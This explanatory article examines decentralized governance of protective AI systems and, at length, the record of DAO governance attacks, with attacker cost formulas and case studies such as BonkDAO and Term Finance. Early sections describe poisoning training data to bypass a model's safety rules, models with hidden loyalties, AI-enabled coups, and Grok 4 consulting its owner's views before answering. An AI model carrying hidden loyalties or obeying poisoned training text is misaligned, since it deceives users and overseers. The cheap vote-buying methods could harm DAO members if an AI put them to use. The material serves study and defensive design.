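# Decentralized governance of AI systems and the record of DAO governance attacks

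## Protective AI, capture, and how token and federated control work

Decentralized governance of an AI system means dividing the power to train, change and run it among many parties, so that none can direct it alone. The idea comes largely from cryptocurrency, where organizations with no owner or board have managed large sums by member vote for about a decade. These decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, have also suffered repeated takeovers and attempted takeovers. Their history is the main evidence on whether dividing control keeps a system out of one party's hands.

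The question matters most for a protective AI, meaning a system whose purpose is to safeguard people's rights or to check those who hold power. Such a system might refuse to help officials track dissidents, or alert the public when a government ignores its courts. Anthropic's Claude models are a partial example. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the text Anthropic uses to shape their values, asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even when Anthropic is the one asking. The example is partial because the text's absolute prohibitions restrict only Claude's own actions and do not oblige it to stop anyone else.

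In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed defensive AI systems, at least as capable as the most dangerous ones, to protect humanity and its democracies from AI pursuing harmful goals. He also warned that an operator might take "unwarranted control" of such a system, which would then become the threat.

Capture occurs when one party gains lasting practical control of a system that exists to serve many. That party doesn't have to own the system or break any of its rules. Not every successful attack is capture. A thief who empties a treasury and disappears has not captured the organization, though someone seeking lasting control may be able to use the same method.

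### Points of capture

Developers train an AI model on large amounts of data, which produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count a model as sound only if nobody has tampered with its weights, its training data, or the infrastructure on which it is trained and run. One party could take over a protective AI at any of five places: these three, the people who change the system, and the people who operate it.

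Training data and objectives are the earliest point of control over an AI. Whoever chooses the data, and the principles developers use to score the model's answers, determines what the AI will treat as a right worth protecting. Outsiders can also influence training. Banerjee and Aarne recount how in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. One person was able to do this alone, though it gave nobody lasting control of the model.

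Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the model, retrain the copy to remove all its protective behavior, and deploy it under the original name.

Updates are a slower route to capture, since a compromised version can replace a sound system next month. The rules for changing a system's governing rules therefore matter a great deal, and they are often missing. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic does not state who must approve changes to the constitution, but also holds that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. Both points seem right. A protective AI that nobody can correct is dangerous, but any channel for correcting it can also be used to capture it.

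Operators are the people who give the running system its instructions and decide who else may use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that develop them, where some staff have privileged access and the safeguards may differ from those on the public version. They warn that power could build up there unnoticed by outsiders. A protective rule can also fail to cover the customer who matters most. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

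Finally, whoever controls the data center can switch the AI off or secretly run a different model in its place. Governments are exposed too. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI-dependent armed forces, AI raises a state's capacity but also makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

### The fear of control by one party

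Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who administer and workers who keep the economy going, and this dependence spreads power through a society. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI systems able to do all of those jobs would remove the dependence. It describes three ways a small group, or one person, could then seize a state. Leaders could replace their staff with AI openly loyal to them alone, build AI systems with hidden loyalties, or keep for themselves the AI that is best at designing weapons, planning and breaking into computers. These methods can also reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until such systems reached the military.

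Forethought said in April 2025 that all this would require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. How worrying it is also depends on whether one believes that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. People who expect AI to automate work without upsetting the military balance have less reason to expect a sudden coup, though many of them still fear a slow concentration of wealth and influence.

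Hidden loyalties limit what any form of public governance can do. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. Public scrutiny can address a loyalty that appears in a model's published rules, but it is much less effective against one trained into the weights. Researchers have already built small models whose loyalties went undetected in tests of outward behavior. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts a related case from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended, and it may well have been, but the effect on the answers would have been the same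 if it were deliberate.

### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a record shared by many computers. The computers must agree on each change, so no single operator can rewrite the record or shut it down. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that run as written when someone calls them. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out when its conditions are met, without a bank or official in between.

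Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that every server on a blockchain repeats every computation, which makes it prohibitively expensive to run a large AI model inside a smart contract. Blockchains also do not keep anything secret by themselves. A protective AI under blockchain governance would therefore run off the blockchain, on ordinary machines that somebody owns.

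A DAO is an organization whose rules and funds are held in smart contracts and whose members change them by voting. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described DAOs early on as entities with their own capital, automation at the center and humans at the edges. A blockchain shows only addresses, and one person can create thousands of them, so counting one vote per address would give control to whoever created the most. DAOs therefore issue governance tokens, tradable digital assets that carry voting rights, and normally count one vote per token.

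*SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), describes how a project typically gives some tokens to early users and allots others to its developers and investors. Anyone can then buy tokens on the open market, much like voting shares in a company. Holders who do not want to follow every vote can often assign their voting power to a delegate, who votes on their behalf. In several large DAOs, a token carries no vote until its holder assigns it to a delegate or to themselves. The survey cites an estimate that DAO treasuries hold more than $30 billion.

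### The life of a proposal

A proposal is a change that a DAO votes on, often with code that runs automatically if the proposal passes. For example, a member of a DAO with one million tokens might want it to pay a firm for a security audit. The stages below follow the general pattern that Feichtinger and colleagues set out, but the numbers are made up.

The member first argues for the audit on a public forum, and perhaps holds an informal poll. This is usually just a courtesy, since in most DAOs only the vote on the blockchain is binding. To submit the proposal formally, the member must hold a minimum number of tokens, say 10,000. The submission contains the code that will transfer the fee. Some DAOs have a committee vet proposals at this stage, but most let anyone with enough tokens proceed.

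A waiting period follows, which the contract counts in blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records its transactions. When it ends, the contract takes a snapshot of token balances, which sets each voter's weight. Tokens bought after the snapshot add no weight in this vote, but someone who sells all their tokens after it can still vote, despite no longer having a stake in the organization.

Voting stays open for a fixed number of blocks. Suppose holders cast 50,000 votes for the audit and 20,000 against. The proposal has a majority, and it also meets this DAO's quorum of 40,000, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs to be valid. It therefore passes with the support of five percent of all tokens.

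In many DAOs the payment still does not go out at once. A timelock, a forced delay between the passing of a proposal and its execution, gives members a last chance to read what they have approved and to react. When it runs out, the contract executes the code and the money moves. No treasurer has to agree. (In some DAOs a trusted party carries out the result by hand, which puts a treasurer back in.)

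### Three designs that are often run together

Proposals to "decentralize" an AI tend to mix three arrangements, and each of them reaches different points of capture.

Token voting suits questions of value better than questions of engineering. Allen and colleagues divide the choices in AI development roughly this way. They argue that a community could usefully weigh in on the data for later stages of training, the values a model should follow and the safety tests it must pass before release. It would have little to contribute on the mass of text used in early training or the internal architecture. Token holders could thus govern objectives, approve updates and appoint operators, but their votes would not ensure that anyone carried out the decisions. When a DAO votes to change its own smart contract, the contract changes. For an AI model that runs elsewhere, Allen and colleagues write, "this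 link is broken," because the weights and the computers stay with whoever has them. Bittensor, a network for distributed machine learning that already uses token voting, is discussed later.

Smart contracts can enforce decisions no matter who makes them. A contract could release payment for computing power only to approved operators, or keep a permanent public list of approved model versions so that anyone can compare the one in use. It could also hold a deposit from the developers and confiscate it if they fail to prove that they trained the model as instructed, which would extend enforcement to training data and updates. But Allen and colleagues judge that methods for verifying how a model was trained fall far short of what the largest models would require. A contract also cannot guard the weights, because it cannot keep data secret, and it cannot inspect a data center by itself.

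A federation of named institutions divides custody. Courts, universities or civil-society groups in several countries might each hold a cryptographic key, and the AI would accept an update, or its weights would become usable, only when enough of them agreed. The usual form is threshold control, in which at least k of n parties must act together. DAOs already use a small version, the multisig, which is a wallet or contract that acts only when a set number of key holders sign. Of the three designs, this one is best suited to controlling the weights, and it could also cover updates and the operators' access. It offers less control over training, because someone still has to build the model, and key holders who sign what a developer gives them may be approving a model with a hidden loyalty.

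Bengio's own plan is a different kind of federation. Independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded, would each develop defensive AI and share their progress, so that if one laboratory went wrong, its system would face several others at least as strong. The plan distributes training as well as custody. It also requires the laboratories to keep their methods confidential so that attackers cannot study them, which is hard to reconcile with a system whose rules and records are public.

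In any federation, the number of key holders can overstate how widely power is divided. Suppose seven universities hold the keys but all rent their servers from the same company. That company can then block every way of recovering from a bad update without holding a key. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* states more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can neutralize every path to recovery.

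### The case for spreading control

The best argument for decentralized control is that a sole owner can be coerced. In February 2026, in Abiri's account, the US Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before put on an American firm. Abiri concludes that legislatures and the public should decide such questions, and that the outcome should not depend on one chief executive's fortitude. Supporters of decentralization can draw a different lesson, which is that the government knew whom to pressure. Allen and colleagues quote the legal scholars De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers on the alternative, systems that run "without the possibility of coercion by any single operator." If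 control really lies with thousands of people in many countries, threatening any one of them achieves little, and anyone trying to seize control again needs the cooperation of many people.

Another argument for governing a protective AI through a DAO is openness. A blockchain could hold a tamper-proof record of the AI's principles and every change to them. Companies can also publish such principles, as Anthropic does, but they can revise them on their own authority. Under a DAO, any change would have to pass a public vote, with a delay that would give opponents time to organize.

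Supporters of DAO governance can also argue that it enforces decisions automatically. Many constitutions have failed because officials declined to carry them out, whereas a smart contract carries out a passed vote without relying on officials who might be reluctant or afraid to act. Supporters can also point out that DAOs have run financial systems worth billions of dollars for years. Corporate governance has a poor record by comparison. Allen and colleagues observe that AI companies' attempts to bind themselves to a public purpose have proved vulnerable to large stakeholders who control resources the companies need, especially computing power.

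Every part of this case rests on a condition that may not hold. Thousands of token holders offer no protection if five of them have most of the votes. A public rule helps only people who can tell what it will do, and automatic enforcement serves whoever wins the vote, including an attacker, as in the Beanstalk takeover of 2022. DAOs are a fair test of these conditions, and in one respect a lenient one, because a DAO's vote actually controls the thing at stake. A voting system that one party can seize in a DAO will be no safer when it governs an AI model in somebody's data center. The questions for the DAO record are how often one party ends up in control when someone tries to take something valuable that many token holders formally control, by what route, and what stopped the attempts that failed.

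## How many DAO attacks are on record, and of what kinds

The main list of attacks on DAOs comes from a 2024 survey by Feichtinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich, which covers 28 incidents on four blockchains between June 2016 and March 2024. The researchers searched the web for papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets, talked to experts, and included every case they knew of. This is a sensible way to collect attacks that people have already noticed and written about, but it does not produce a representative sample of DAOs, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from it.

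The researchers also run a website for the list and ask readers to report new incidents. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a later, higher total of at least 33 documented attacks since 2016. The increase may not reflect any new attacks, because 33 is also the sum of the survey's 28 incidents and the five possible attacks the survey took from academic papers and reports.

Of the 28 incidents, 17 succeeded and seven failed. The other four have no outcome and are attacks only in a loose sense. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, delegated voting tokens that belonged to its customers and said it did so by accident. A bug at Tally, a website where DAO members vote, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favor. The other two are ongoing markets where people pay for votes.

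The term "successful" is also loose, since it covers Wonderland DAO, where a convicted criminal had become treasury manager under a pseudonym. Feichtinger and colleagues give damage figures for 13 of the successful attacks, totaling about $307 million. Beanstalk, The DAO and Mango Markets account for roughly nine-tenths of that, while the median was $2 million. The list contains many more thefts than captures, in which an attacker gains control of the project. The clearest capture was at Steemit, a blockchain project where the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30 percent of the tokens in 2020 and eventually won control.

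### Four kinds of attack

The survey sorts incidents by the attacker's method, using four broad categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Pays for votes, or for voting power without acquiring the tokens | 4 | Venus, 2021: a proposer promised supporters $29 million in tokens |
| Token control | Wins a vote with tokens the attacker owns or borrows | 14 | Yuan Finance, 2021: an attacker bought 4% of the tokens and voted through a change of control |
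| Human-computer interaction | Exploits voters' behavior or the websites they rely on | 9 | Tornado Cash, 2023: an attacker imitated an earlier proposal and hid harmful code in the copy |
| Code and protocol | Exploits a flaw in the DAO's contracts or in the financial system attached to them | 9 | The DAO, 2016: an attacker used a loophole to withdraw the same money repeatedly |

The broad category of human-computer interaction includes faulty voting websites, misleading proposals, floods of proposals that wear voters out, people who hide their identity to gain a position of trust, and last-minute votes that leave opponents no time to respond.

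The counts add up to 36 because eight of the 28 incidents combined several methods. At Synthetify, for instance, the attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote and also hid the theft behind a stream of spam proposals, so the case counts as both token control and human-computer interaction. The total exceeds the number of incidents by exactly eight, which suggests that each combined attack falls into two categories. Half of the incidents involved token control, but because the categories overlap, the four percentages add up to more than 100.

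Nine of the 28 incidents involved a flaw in code or in a connected protocol. Fixing every bug in the contracts would have made no difference in the other 19, about two-thirds of the total.

### What auditors look for

DAOs often hire outside firms to audit their smart contracts. Feichtinger and colleagues collected ten critical vulnerabilities found in these audits, and almost all were flaws in code. In one DAO, members could vote again on the same proposal without losing their earlier vote. In another, the contract checked only whether the votes in favor reached the quorum, so a proposal could pass with more votes against than for. The researchers acknowledge that ten is a small number, but audits that found nothing critical also focused on code. A smart contract auditor writing for the security firm Neodyme likewise reports that auditors often disregard social engineering and that the platforms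 that pay rewards for reported bugs exclude it.

Part of this gap between audits and incidents probably exists because audits work. Developers fix the flaws that auditors find, so the attacks that do happen come disproportionately from weaknesses nobody was paid to examine. But audits of a protective AI could easily leave similar weaknesses unexamined. Its developers might commission thorough tests of the model and the voting contract while nobody works out what a majority of the votes would cost, or whether voters can understand the updates they are approving.

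The share of attacks that exploit code rather than people also depends on what a list counts. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) links 22 crimes in decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) to the governance tokens of 14 DAOs, with direct losses of $613 million. Half exploited vulnerable contracts, and others involved phishing or hijacked web addresses. Many such crimes steal from a service that a DAO runs without affecting the DAO's votes, so the ETH Zurich list is a better guide to who ends up in control.

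### Turnout and exposure in 26 DAOs

Besides collecting incidents, Feichtinger and colleagues measured how vulnerable 26 DAOs were on March 31, 2024. They chose a mix of the largest DAOs on Ethereum and its associated networks and some much smaller ones.

Over each DAO's last five executed votes, members voted with an average of only about 5 percent of all tokens. The median was about 3 percent; Curve, at 47 percent, pulls up the average. In the 20 DAOs that require delegation, turnout was 34 percent of the delegated tokens.

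The two averages differ so much because most holders never delegate. Suppose a DAO has one million tokens, of which holders have delegated 150,000. If a third of those take part, about 50,000 tokens, or 5 percent of the total, decide the vote. An attacker with 60,000 tokens would win an ordinary vote. With slightly more than 150,000, the attacker would win even if every existing delegate voted no, provided nobody delegated more tokens before the snapshot.

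An attacker would still have to obtain that many tokens. The researchers looked at how many were for sale on Uniswap, a large exchange that runs on smart contracts. Uniswap had enough tokens to submit a proposal in 17 DAOs, but enough to exceed average turnout in only two and enough to exceed all delegated votes in none. These figures are lower bounds because they leave out exchanges run by companies, such as Binance.

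In six of the DAOs, at least one address already held more tokens than all holders together had delegated, so its owner could have gained a majority by delegating those tokens, without buying any more. In three, a single delegate already had a majority of the delegated votes. The potential reward can also be large. Ampleforth's treasury, even without its own governance tokens, was worth about five times as much as all the delegated votes. According to the survey, smaller DAOs tend to be more at risk, partly because they have fewer resources for defense.

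### Limits of the incident record

A list of incidents can show that a method has worked against a real organization with money at stake, but not how likely an attack is, because there is no agreed number of DAOs to divide by. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) covered 16,427 DAOs. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) started with the 7,864 organizations listed on Tally in October 2026, but fewer than half had ever had a proposal. Only 636 remained after the researchers removed test projects, duplicates and organizations without a standard token on a live blockchain. Cai and colleagues, looking only at Ethereum, counted 358 DAOs with public code and executed proposals.

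Dividing the 28 incidents by the largest and smallest of these totals gives 0.2 percent and 8 percent. Neither figure is a risk estimate, because both count an abandoned experiment the same as a billion-dollar treasury and ignore how long each DAO has been exposed to attack. Madhwal and colleagues explicitly decline to infer how often governance fails from the incidents they discuss. The DAO record also provides no basis for calculating the probability that token holders would lose control of an AI.

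Of the 24 attacks with a clear outcome, 17 succeeded, or about 70 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because a malicious proposal that members quickly vote down rarely makes the news. The absence of these failed attacks from the list makes token voting look weaker than it is, and would exaggerate the danger to an AI governed the same way.

Successful attacks also go unreported. Cai and colleagues examined more than 10,000 executed proposals on Ethereum and found 69 malicious ones that nobody had reported, more than twice the number of incidents in the survey. The affected projects have confirmed nine. The 69 proposals involved a little over 500 ether (Ethereum's currency) in total, or about seven each, which helps explain why they attracted so little attention.

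Even those thefts left a public transfer for researchers to find. A founder who keeps a majority of the votes under several addresses, or a buyer who pays delegates in private, leaves far less evidence. Feichtinger and colleagues note that researchers have built prototypes for vote buying that other members could not detect, though no one is known to have used them. The record may include only four bribery cases partly because bribery can be hidden so well. This bias toward visible attacks is the most serious one for judging AI governance, because whoever captures a protective AI would want the public to keep trusting it, and might change only how it treats a few people or subjects. A record made up mostly of emptied treasuries will understate that risk.

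Neglected projects are almost certainly over-represented on the list relative to the money DAOs control, though they may be no more common there than among DAOs as a whole. Synthetify's DAO had been inactive for ten months when an attacker emptied it, and interest in Indexed Finance, another target, had declined after a hack two years earlier. Inactivity is common among DAOs generally. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied in detail had completed a vote in the previous year, and The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities of DAOs* cites a study in which half of all DAOs had fewer than ten voters. Other studies lean toward large, active DAOs. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), for example, selected DAOs with the largest treasuries and excluded those with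 no recent vote.

Attacks on dormant DAOs overstate the danger to an AI that thousands of people watch closely. But a protective AI might go years without having to refuse anyone powerful, and its voters could lose interest in the meantime, as token holders often have. Those attacks would then be a fairly good indication of the danger.

Many of the largest DAOs have never been taken over. Aave, Lido, Arbitrum and Optimism do not appear among the survey's incidents. MakerDAO and Compound do, but nobody gained lasting control of either in those incidents. The Defiant covered a further attack on Compound, which shows that size does not guarantee safety, but the survival of so many rich targets is evidence in favor of DAO governance.

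The implications of these DAOs' survival depend on why they survived. Wide participation may have protected some of them, which would be encouraging for a decentralized AI. In others, insiders may hold so many votes that no outsider could win, or a small committee may be able to cancel any proposal. In those cases, concentrated power protected the DAO. Most attackers on the list wanted money, so a DAO was reasonably safe from them if buying the votes cost more than the treasury would yield. A government that wanted to silence a protective AI would not need to make a profit, so that cost might not deter it.

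## Buying enough tokens to win a vote

Half of the incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected involved token control, and the simplest way to control tokens is to buy them. This doesn't require a flaw in the code or break any rule of the contract. An attacker can calculate beforehand, largely from public data, whether the purchase is worth it.

### The attacker's calculation

Pranav Garimidi, Scott Duke Kominers and Tim Roughgarden described the sum in 2022 in a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*. (The publisher is the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.) They count a DAO as secure if an attacker's profit would be negative. Designers can aim for that by lowering the value of an attack, raising the cost of voting power, or raising the cost of using it. With the costs split a little more finely, the sum is:

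Profit = V − (C − R) − E − pF

V is what control is worth to the attacker, C is the price of the tokens, and R is what the attacker gets for selling them afterwards. E is the expense of getting the proposal through, such as fees and the cost of waiting. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance p that someone catches and punishes the attacker, multiplied by the resulting loss F.

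The attacker has to raise C, the price of the tokens, but loses only C − R, where R is the amount recovered by selling them. Someone who buys $4 million of tokens and sells them the next day for $3.5 million has paid $500,000 for the vote. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the token's price may fall while the attacker holds it, especially if the attack does damage, and that the attacker pays trading fees on both the purchase and the sale. The attacker can hedge the price risk with derivatives if a market for them exists, and could profit from the damage by betting heavily enough on a fall.

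The market does not screen out attackers, because attackers and devoted supporters both buy large amounts at rising prices. a16z crypto calls this the indistinguishability problem. Easy trading makes it worse by letting attackers, as well as ordinary members, buy tokens quickly.

### How many tokens are enough

An attacker has to outvote the people who actually vote and meet the quorum, so the total supply of tokens is a poor guide to how many the attacker needs. In a DAO where only votes in favor count toward the quorum, an attacker without allies needs more tokens than the opposition casts, or enough to reach the quorum, whichever is greater.

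Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens priced at $1 each. If turnout is 5 percent, holders cast 500,000 votes. That turnout is close to the average in the survey and to the 4 to 5 percent that OpenZeppelin's *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind* gives as usual for Compound. Even if all those votes oppose the attacker, 500,001 newly bought tokens are enough to win. At the listed price, they cost about $0.5 million and give the attacker control of whatever the DAO controls.

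A quorum of 4 percent would change nothing here, because the attacker has to buy more than that anyway. A quorum of 10 percent would double the attacker's cost to $1 million, but it would also block every ordinary proposal, since holders of only 5 percent of tokens normally vote. DAOs with low turnout therefore usually have to keep their quorums low.

The same arithmetic gives the total value a token supply must have to deter a given attacker. If control is worth $1 billion to the attacker and turnout is 5 percent, then 5 percent of the tokens must cost more than $1 billion, so the full supply must be worth more than $20 billion. At 30 percent turnout, the full supply would need to be worth about $3.3 billion.

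These figures are based on the attacker losing the whole purchase price, so they overstate how secure the vote is. An attacker who could resell the tokens for 60 percent of the purchase price would lose only 40 percent. At 5 percent turnout, the token would then have to be worth $50 billion to deter an attacker willing to lose $1 billion. If the attacker could recover everything, the only obstacles left would be raising the money and the risk of punishment.

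### Price impact and defensive turnout

Large purchases push up the price. Many tokens trade in automated pools, in which a smart contract holds tokens and dollars and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the example DAO's pool holds one million tokens and $1 million, which makes the listed price $1. Buying 500,000 tokens halves the tokens in the pool, so the dollars must double to $2 million. The attacker pays $1 million, an average of $2 per token and twice the listed price, and the price of the next token is $4.

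Other traders affect how much of that extra cost the attacker bears. If nobody else trades, the attacker can sell the tokens back to the pool for the same $1 million, less fees. But a price of $4 for a token that was recently worth $1 attracts sellers. If they bring the price back to $1 before the attacker sells, the 500,000 tokens fetch about $333,000, a loss of roughly $667,000. If the attack also ruins the project, the tokens may fetch almost nothing.

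Patient buyers can avoid much of this. a16z crypto describes an attacker who accumulates tokens slowly through many anonymous accounts, which would make the DAO look more decentralized than it is. Buyers can also avoid the open market through a private deal, as Justin Sun did when he got his 30 percent of the Steem tokens by approaching one of the project's founders.

Opponents can also raise the cost of an attack by voting. If holders of 20 percent of all tokens in the example DAO are alerted and vote against the proposal, the attacker needs two million tokens, twice as many as the pool holds. To be certain of winning, the attacker would need more than half the supply.

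This defense has worked, even in small projects. In 2026 an attacker proposed replacing two core contracts of hyUSD, a token on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for over a year. About $80,000 was at risk, plus the tokens that holders had staked on it. The platform's developers received an automatic alert when the proposal appeared, looked into the proposer's address, and warned holders on Telegram. Holders staked enough against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours. This account comes from Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026). Hypernative sells the alert system, but the sequence of events is plausible and the vote was public.

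The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* covers a similar case from March 2026. An attacker used about $1,800 of tokens to reach the quorum for a proposal that put roughly $1 million at risk. Later voters turned the count against the proposal.

Defenders can't be sure such a lead will last. During the Moonwell vote, the security firm Blockful warned in a statement quoted by DL News that the attacker might have "hidden wallets, ready to vote in the last block." It advised the team to use an emergency power rather than rely on the count. In DAOs that require delegation, holders must also delegate before the snapshot for their tokens to count, and Feichtinger and colleagues explain that an attacker can time a proposal to give them very little notice.

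### Purchases and attempts since 2022

| Case | Attacker's outlay | Sum taken or at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Finance, February 2022 | Not known | About $470,000 | Attacker took the funds and kept control |
| YAM, July 2022 | Not known | $3.1 million | Team stopped the proposal |
| Indexed Finance, November 2023 | Not known | Tokens left over from a failed project | Voters beat one attacker; a second settled for about $10,000 |
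| Moonwell, March 2026 | About $1,800 | About $1.08 million | Later votes turned the count |
| Token of Power, June 2026 | Up to 662 ether | About $1.58 million | Attacker took the funds |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | About $4.4 million, much of it recoverable | About $20 million | Attacker took the funds |
| Term Finance, August 2026 | About $1,000 | About $8.5 million | Attacker took the funds |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | Not known | About $1 million | Attacker gained control |

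Build Finance was a DAO that funded new ventures built around its own token, BUILD. In February 2022 a member accumulated enough BUILD to dominate its votes. The member's first proposal failed, but a second one passed and gave the member the power to issue new tokens. The member created more than a billion of them, sold off the DAO's holdings, and ended up with about 160 ether, then worth some $470,000. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) use the case to argue that people have an incentive to rob a DAO when it is worth more than the tokens needed to control its votes.

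That attack gave the attacker permanent control, because they could create more voting tokens whenever the other members might outvote them. Losing the first vote hadn't ended the attempt. A buyer who loses still owns the tokens and can try again, so the defenders have to win every vote.

Attackers targeted YAM, a financial project, in December 2021, July 2022 and September 2026. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) describes the July attempt. The attacker submitted a proposal in a way that made it hard for members to notice, and it initially reached the quorum. Its code would have handed over control of a $3.1 million treasury, but the team stopped it in time. YAM compared the attempt to the one in December.

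The attacks on Indexed Finance, a portfolio management project, show how briefly an attacker needs to own the tokens. Within ten hours on November 16, 2023, the first attacker bought the project's tokens, delegated them to the same account, made a proposal, voted for it, and sold the tokens. The proposal would have given the attacker the power to issue new tokens and control of the contract that held the project's remaining assets. One of the founders appealed for votes against it, and it narrowly failed.

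Selling early had given the DAO another defense against the attacker, because its rules let anyone cancel a proposal once the proposal's author no longer held enough tokens to submit one. Feichtinger and colleagues report that nobody cancelled it.

As a last resort, members then drafted a proposal to send the assets to a contract that nobody could control, which would have locked them away forever. A second attacker arrived on November 22 with more tokens than the first, and the opposition had too few to win. But the members' proposal was a day older and would take effect first, and this attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on it. The members could therefore keep the assets from the attacker, but only by losing them too. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. Afterwards the DAO handed control of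 the assets to a multisig of former contributors rather than rely on token votes again.

Buying enough tokens to win a vote can be expensive. In June 2026, an attacker drained about $1.58 million from Token of Power. The security firm TRM Labs traced the attack's funding to 662 ether, according to Bitcoinist. That ether was probably worth an amount of the same order as the sum taken, so the profit would have depended heavily on how much of it the attacker got back.

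#### BonkDAO

BonkDAO governs BONK, a popular token on the Solana blockchain. On June 30, 2026, an anonymous account submitted a reform proposal that also contained an instruction to transfer 4.43 trillion BONK to an account the submitter controlled. On July 4 and 5, another account gathered about 882.1 billion BONK, slightly more than the quorum of 879.95 billion, or 1 percent of the supply. The proposal passed on July 6, and the contract moved the treasury at once because the DAO had set no delay. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) values the loss at $21.2 million. Other estimates range from $19.3 million to $20.5 million, depending on the BONK price used.

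Only 711 million BONK opposed the proposal. At the price the attacker paid, those votes were worth about $3,500. The quorum therefore accounted for nearly the whole cost of the attack, and it still came to less than a quarter of the treasury. (QuillAudits gives turnout as 2.9 percent, but the votes it lists add up to only about 1 percent of the supply.)

Estimates of the attacker's spending differ. QuillAudits and another security firm, Halborn, put it at about $4.4 million. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis found the attacker bought $8 million of BONK on an exchange and borrowed more. The lower figure is more consistent with the vote, since Hypernative valued the entire winning stake at about $4.1 million.

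The net cost was much lower by any of these accounts. The attacker withdrew the stake after the vote and, according to Chainalysis, began selling $5.3 million of the bought and borrowed tokens about an hour later. Hypernative concludes that the attack cost no more than the transaction fees. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because BONK's price fell by more than 10 percent over the next day, but even a 20 percent loss on $4.4 million would have been less than $1 million.

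Spending the proceeds was harder, because the attack had lowered the value of BONK, the token the treasury held, and two large exchanges had suspended BONK transfers. The attacker sent $188,000 to an exchange and moved the rest into a multisig. *BonkDAO*, an account published by Rekt, a site where anonymous writers cover crypto thefts, reported in July that nobody had been charged and no funds had been frozen. People also disagreed over whether a crime had occurred, with one industry adviser quoted by COIN360 asking, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?"

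#### Term Finance

Term Finance runs lending vaults, pools of depositors' money that outside managers invest. Depositors could vote on changes to a vault only after converting their shares into separate voting tokens, and hardly any did. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that nobody had taken part in five earlier votes. In the main ether vault, only one account could vote, and it held 0.05 tokens.

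On August 17, 2026, an attacker deposited half an ether in that vault, converted the shares, and held 0.4852 of the 0.5352 existing voting tokens, or 90.7 percent. Term required 5 percent participation but measured it against the tokens that depositors had converted, not against all deposits, so the attacker met the requirement alone. Another account took over five smaller vaults in the same way. On August 23, the attacker's proposals switched off the main vault's seven-day delay and withdrew money from all six vaults. The main vault lost nearly all its ether, and the five smaller ones lost part of their holdings.

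The widely reported cost of $951 is the price of half an ether on the day of the deposit, according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*. At the August 23 price, half an ether would have cost about $1,190. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of "less than $30" covers only the five smaller vaults, at $5 each. The attacker took 2,841.74 ether and 1,679,639 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, for a total of about $8.5 million. This is in line with the estimates from the security firms PeckShield and CertiK in The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

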